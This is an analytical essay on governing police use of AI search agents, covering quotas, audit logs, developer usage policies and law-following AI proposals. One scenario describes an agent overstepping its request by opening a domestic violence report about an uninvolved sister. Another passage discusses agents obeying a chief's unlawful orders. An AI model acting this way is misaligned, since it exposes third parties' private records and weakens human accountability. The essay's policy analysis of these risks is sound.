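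Technology-neutral drafting may not make a law last longer. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, points to copyright law, which has relied on neutral default rules for four decades. Congress has still had to revise it many times, and the law has treated equivalent technologies differently. Greenberg proposes writing laws for known technologies, with some neutrality within each field, and letting courts and agencies decide whether and how those laws apply to new ones. A police agency could follow this advice more easily than Congress because it can review its list of covered tools every year.

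Supporters of neutrality still have to decide what a new rule should treat alike. Orin Kerr, who developed the theory of equilibrium-adjustment, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that the Fourth Amendment should do online roughly what it does offline. The defence lawyer Rick Horowitz objects that the Supreme Court has got the offline rules badly wrong. If he is right, a neutral approach would carry the Court's mistakes over to the internet.

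Unenumerated (2005), another blog, argues that governments seeking to preserve their existing ability to wiretap tend to choose a baseline from a time when wiretapping was unusually easy, such as the era of copper telephone lines. For police databases, the baseline could be the paper file, the typed query or last year's script. A rule that limited an agent to what the script could do would still preserve a great deal of power to search.

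### A rule triggered by effect

A neutral rule could require extra checks only when a user's searches have a large effect, measured by the number of people searched for or sources joined. For example, an agency could require a supervisor's review whenever one analyst searches for more than 100 people in a day or joins four or more sources about one person. The table compares this rule with one that applies whenever an analyst uses AI.

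| Case | Covered by the AI rule? | Covered by the effect rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Detective types in one plate | No | No |
| AI agent looks up one plate | Yes | No |
| AI summarises records about one man from two sources | Yes | No |
| Conventional script looks up 1,000 plates | No | Yes |
| Analyst joins six sources by hand | No | Yes, if the system can tell |
| AI agent searches for 3,000 people | Yes | Yes |

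The script shows the difference between the two rules most clearly. Under the AI rule, it runs without a review, and the agency might argue with its vendor about whether adding a small language model makes it AI. The effect rule requires the system to pause the script after the hundredth person, and nobody has to classify the software.

The same rule counts people instead of naming kinds of software, so it would avoid the doubt about whether the FBI's approval rule for batches covers an AI agent.

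The effect rule shares some weaknesses with quotas. It needs a monthly limit as well as a daily one, and no practical threshold would catch an officer who looks up one woman. An analyst could also divide the list among colleagues, or download a whole table and run the script on the copy. The system should therefore count the people in any records that leave the database, even if a single query exports them all.

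The effect rule also doesn't address errors introduced by the AI. Even in a dossier on one person, an agent may invent a conviction or include a stranger's arrest record. It therefore makes sense for rules about checking and disclosing AI output to name the technology, as the California and Utah laws do. The EU's two-person check on biometric identifications also depends on the tool used. But the risk of AI errors is no reason to exempt the script from limits on how many people an analyst may search for.

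### Limits set by AI developers

Developers also set limits through usage policies, the terms customers accept when they use a model. In early 2026 such limits led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

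Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that the government could already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He warned that AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, and that no company should dictate the military's operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

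The two sides disagreed partly about what the law already prohibits. If mass surveillance is always illegal, a contract that allows only lawful uses rules it out. But if the government may lawfully buy and combine the records, as Amodei argued, the exception forbids something the law permits. The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters cannot remove a company's executives, but that is an argument for Congress to write the limit. Until Congress does, a developer's refusal may be the only restriction on some kinds of dossier.

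A usage policy is also a poor substitute for an agency's own controls. The developer usually can't see the case file, and the customer can switch to a model with looser terms.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

A more ambitious proposal is to design the agent itself to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break those laws. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman".

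Earlier proposals mostly translated a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, as it does on corporations. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes this as giving the agent legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. The proposal mainly concerns future agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, a much higher standard than the search agents discussed here have to meet.

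They present this as an addition to holding people liable, and they think it matters most in government. Legal immunity often protects officials and the state when they break the law, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to deter them. An agent's refusal to help break the law doesn't depend on that threat.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that advanced models are trained rather than programmed, so nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. An agency therefore can't program obedience to the law the way it programs a cap of 300 people. The database should keep enforcing its own limits in case the agent's judgement fails.

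Existing law may also be the wrong standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For example, looking up one car's owner may be lawful, so an agent that checks each search separately could lawfully look up the owners of all 3,000 cars in a town.

Ordinary snooping is also hard for a law-following agent to detect, because a request for a woman's address may be lawful from a detective investigating a burglary and unlawful from her former husband. Unless the agent has information about the case and the user's connection to her, it would either help both users or obstruct both.

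These questions remain open. More than 40 scholars met to discuss them in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### An agent shared by a team

Suppose six detectives share an AI agent during a murder inquiry. One uploads a list of the victim's contacts, another adds a name by voice during a meeting, and the next morning a third asks for a summary of everyone on the list. The added name belongs to a detective's former husband, who has no connection to the murder.

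Controls that attach only to the person fail here if the log lists the team or the agent instead of an individual. The agency could blame the team's leader, who may never have seen the list, or the detective who asked for the summary, who did not choose the name. Delegated credentials help by recording who gave each instruction. The agency should also record which detective added each person to the shared list and hold that detective accountable for the reason.

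Controls on the tool alone fail in a different way. If six detectives share an agent with a quota of 300 people a day, 50 for each detective, one who misuses it can search for all 300, six times his share. His searches would stay within the cap, and nobody would know which detective to question. The agent may also retain records that one detective was entitled to see and show them to another who was not, so it should check the reader's permissions before showing each result.

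Under the combined position, each detective has a separate quota and is accountable for the names he or she adds. This still fails if detectives dictate names into one colleague's open session. The agency could discourage that by having the software prompt for the identity of the person adding each name.

### An agent that searches beyond the request

In another case, the detective investigating the burglary asks the agent who owns a car and whether the owner appears in similar cases. The agent finds the owner's sister at the same address, opens a domestic violence report she made years ago and adds it to the summary.

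A rule that holds the detective responsible for every search in her name would punish her for a choice she did not make and may not have seen. The punishment would also come too late to protect the sister. Criminal law would also be hard to apply, because many offences depend on intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes that concepts like intent can't be straightforwardly applied to AI systems, so the search might not involve criminal intent.

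If the agency excused her completely, a dishonest detective could ask the agent to "find anything useful about this address" and blame the software for whatever it opened. The agency could instead ask whether a careful analyst would have expected the instruction to lead to that search. It would then excuse her if she had asked a narrow question about a car, but not if she had asked for everything about the household. In either case she would be responsible for what she did after reading the report.

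A limit in the tool works much better here, provided the database blocks burglary inquiries from opening domestic violence reports. It fails if the sister's record is an old burglary report that the agent may open but doesn't need. Applying controls to both the person and the tool leaves the same gap, though an auditor could at least trace the search. The agency should log the search as a fault in the agent and narrow the agent's permissions, since retraining the detective would not stop the agent from doing the same for her colleagues.

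### A superior who orders the search

Suppose a lieutenant tells an analyst to compile a dossier on a journalist who has criticised the department. The lieutenant gives the order in person and never touches the system, so only the analyst's name appears in the log.

A lieutenant may order an analyst to run an improper search. If controls attach only to the person who searches, the agency will probably punish the analyst when it should punish the lieutenant. The analyst should have refused, but the lieutenant writes her appraisal. A better rule would let her record who gave the order, protect her from retaliation and hold the lieutenant accountable. A limit in the tool can also help her. If the software requires a second approver from another unit, she can tell the lieutenant that she can't run the search alone.

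A limit on the tool fails if the lieutenant can open a false case or get an administrator to change the permissions. Controls on both the person and the tool are more likely to stop him, because he would need help from someone outside his command and would leave a record of the change. They still depend on someone above him wanting to stop him.

### When the agency's leaders are the misusers

Nobody inside the agency can enforce the controls against an order from its chief, because the chief can loosen any of them and decides whom to discipline. Per-user controls may even help a chief who controls the audit log, since the chief can use it to identify an analyst who has been looking into the chief's orders.

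A chief with an AI agent also needs fewer willing subordinates. Suppose, for illustration, that compiling 50 dossiers on local critics by hand takes five analysts, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing or reporting the order. The chance that at least one does so is about 67 per cent. If one analyst can do the work with an agent, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and if the chief instructs the agent himself, it falls to zero because no analyst is involved. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in government that are not designed to follow the law may be much more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders.

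A law-following agent could restore some of that resistance. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments must verify before deployment that agents will obey the law even when told not to. An outside tester could order the agent to compile a dossier on an invented critic and see whether it refused. But a chief who wanted obedience could choose another agent or have his staff use a script, unless a law prevented him. The agent would also have no grounds to refuse if the legislature had made the dossier lawful.

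Therefore, only controls that leaders don't run can restrain them. A court can require a warrant, and an independent inspectorate can receive a copy of every log entry as it is made, so that nobody in the agency can delete an entry unnoticed. The inspectorate also needs its own staff and budget. The FBI's internal audit office lost its separate leadership in a reorganisation, and outside lawyers discovered the bureau's unrecorded filter searches only years after its reforms began. Even an independent inspectorate will miss searches that the system never logs, so the agency should have to show inspectors every way of reaching the data before it switches on a new tool.
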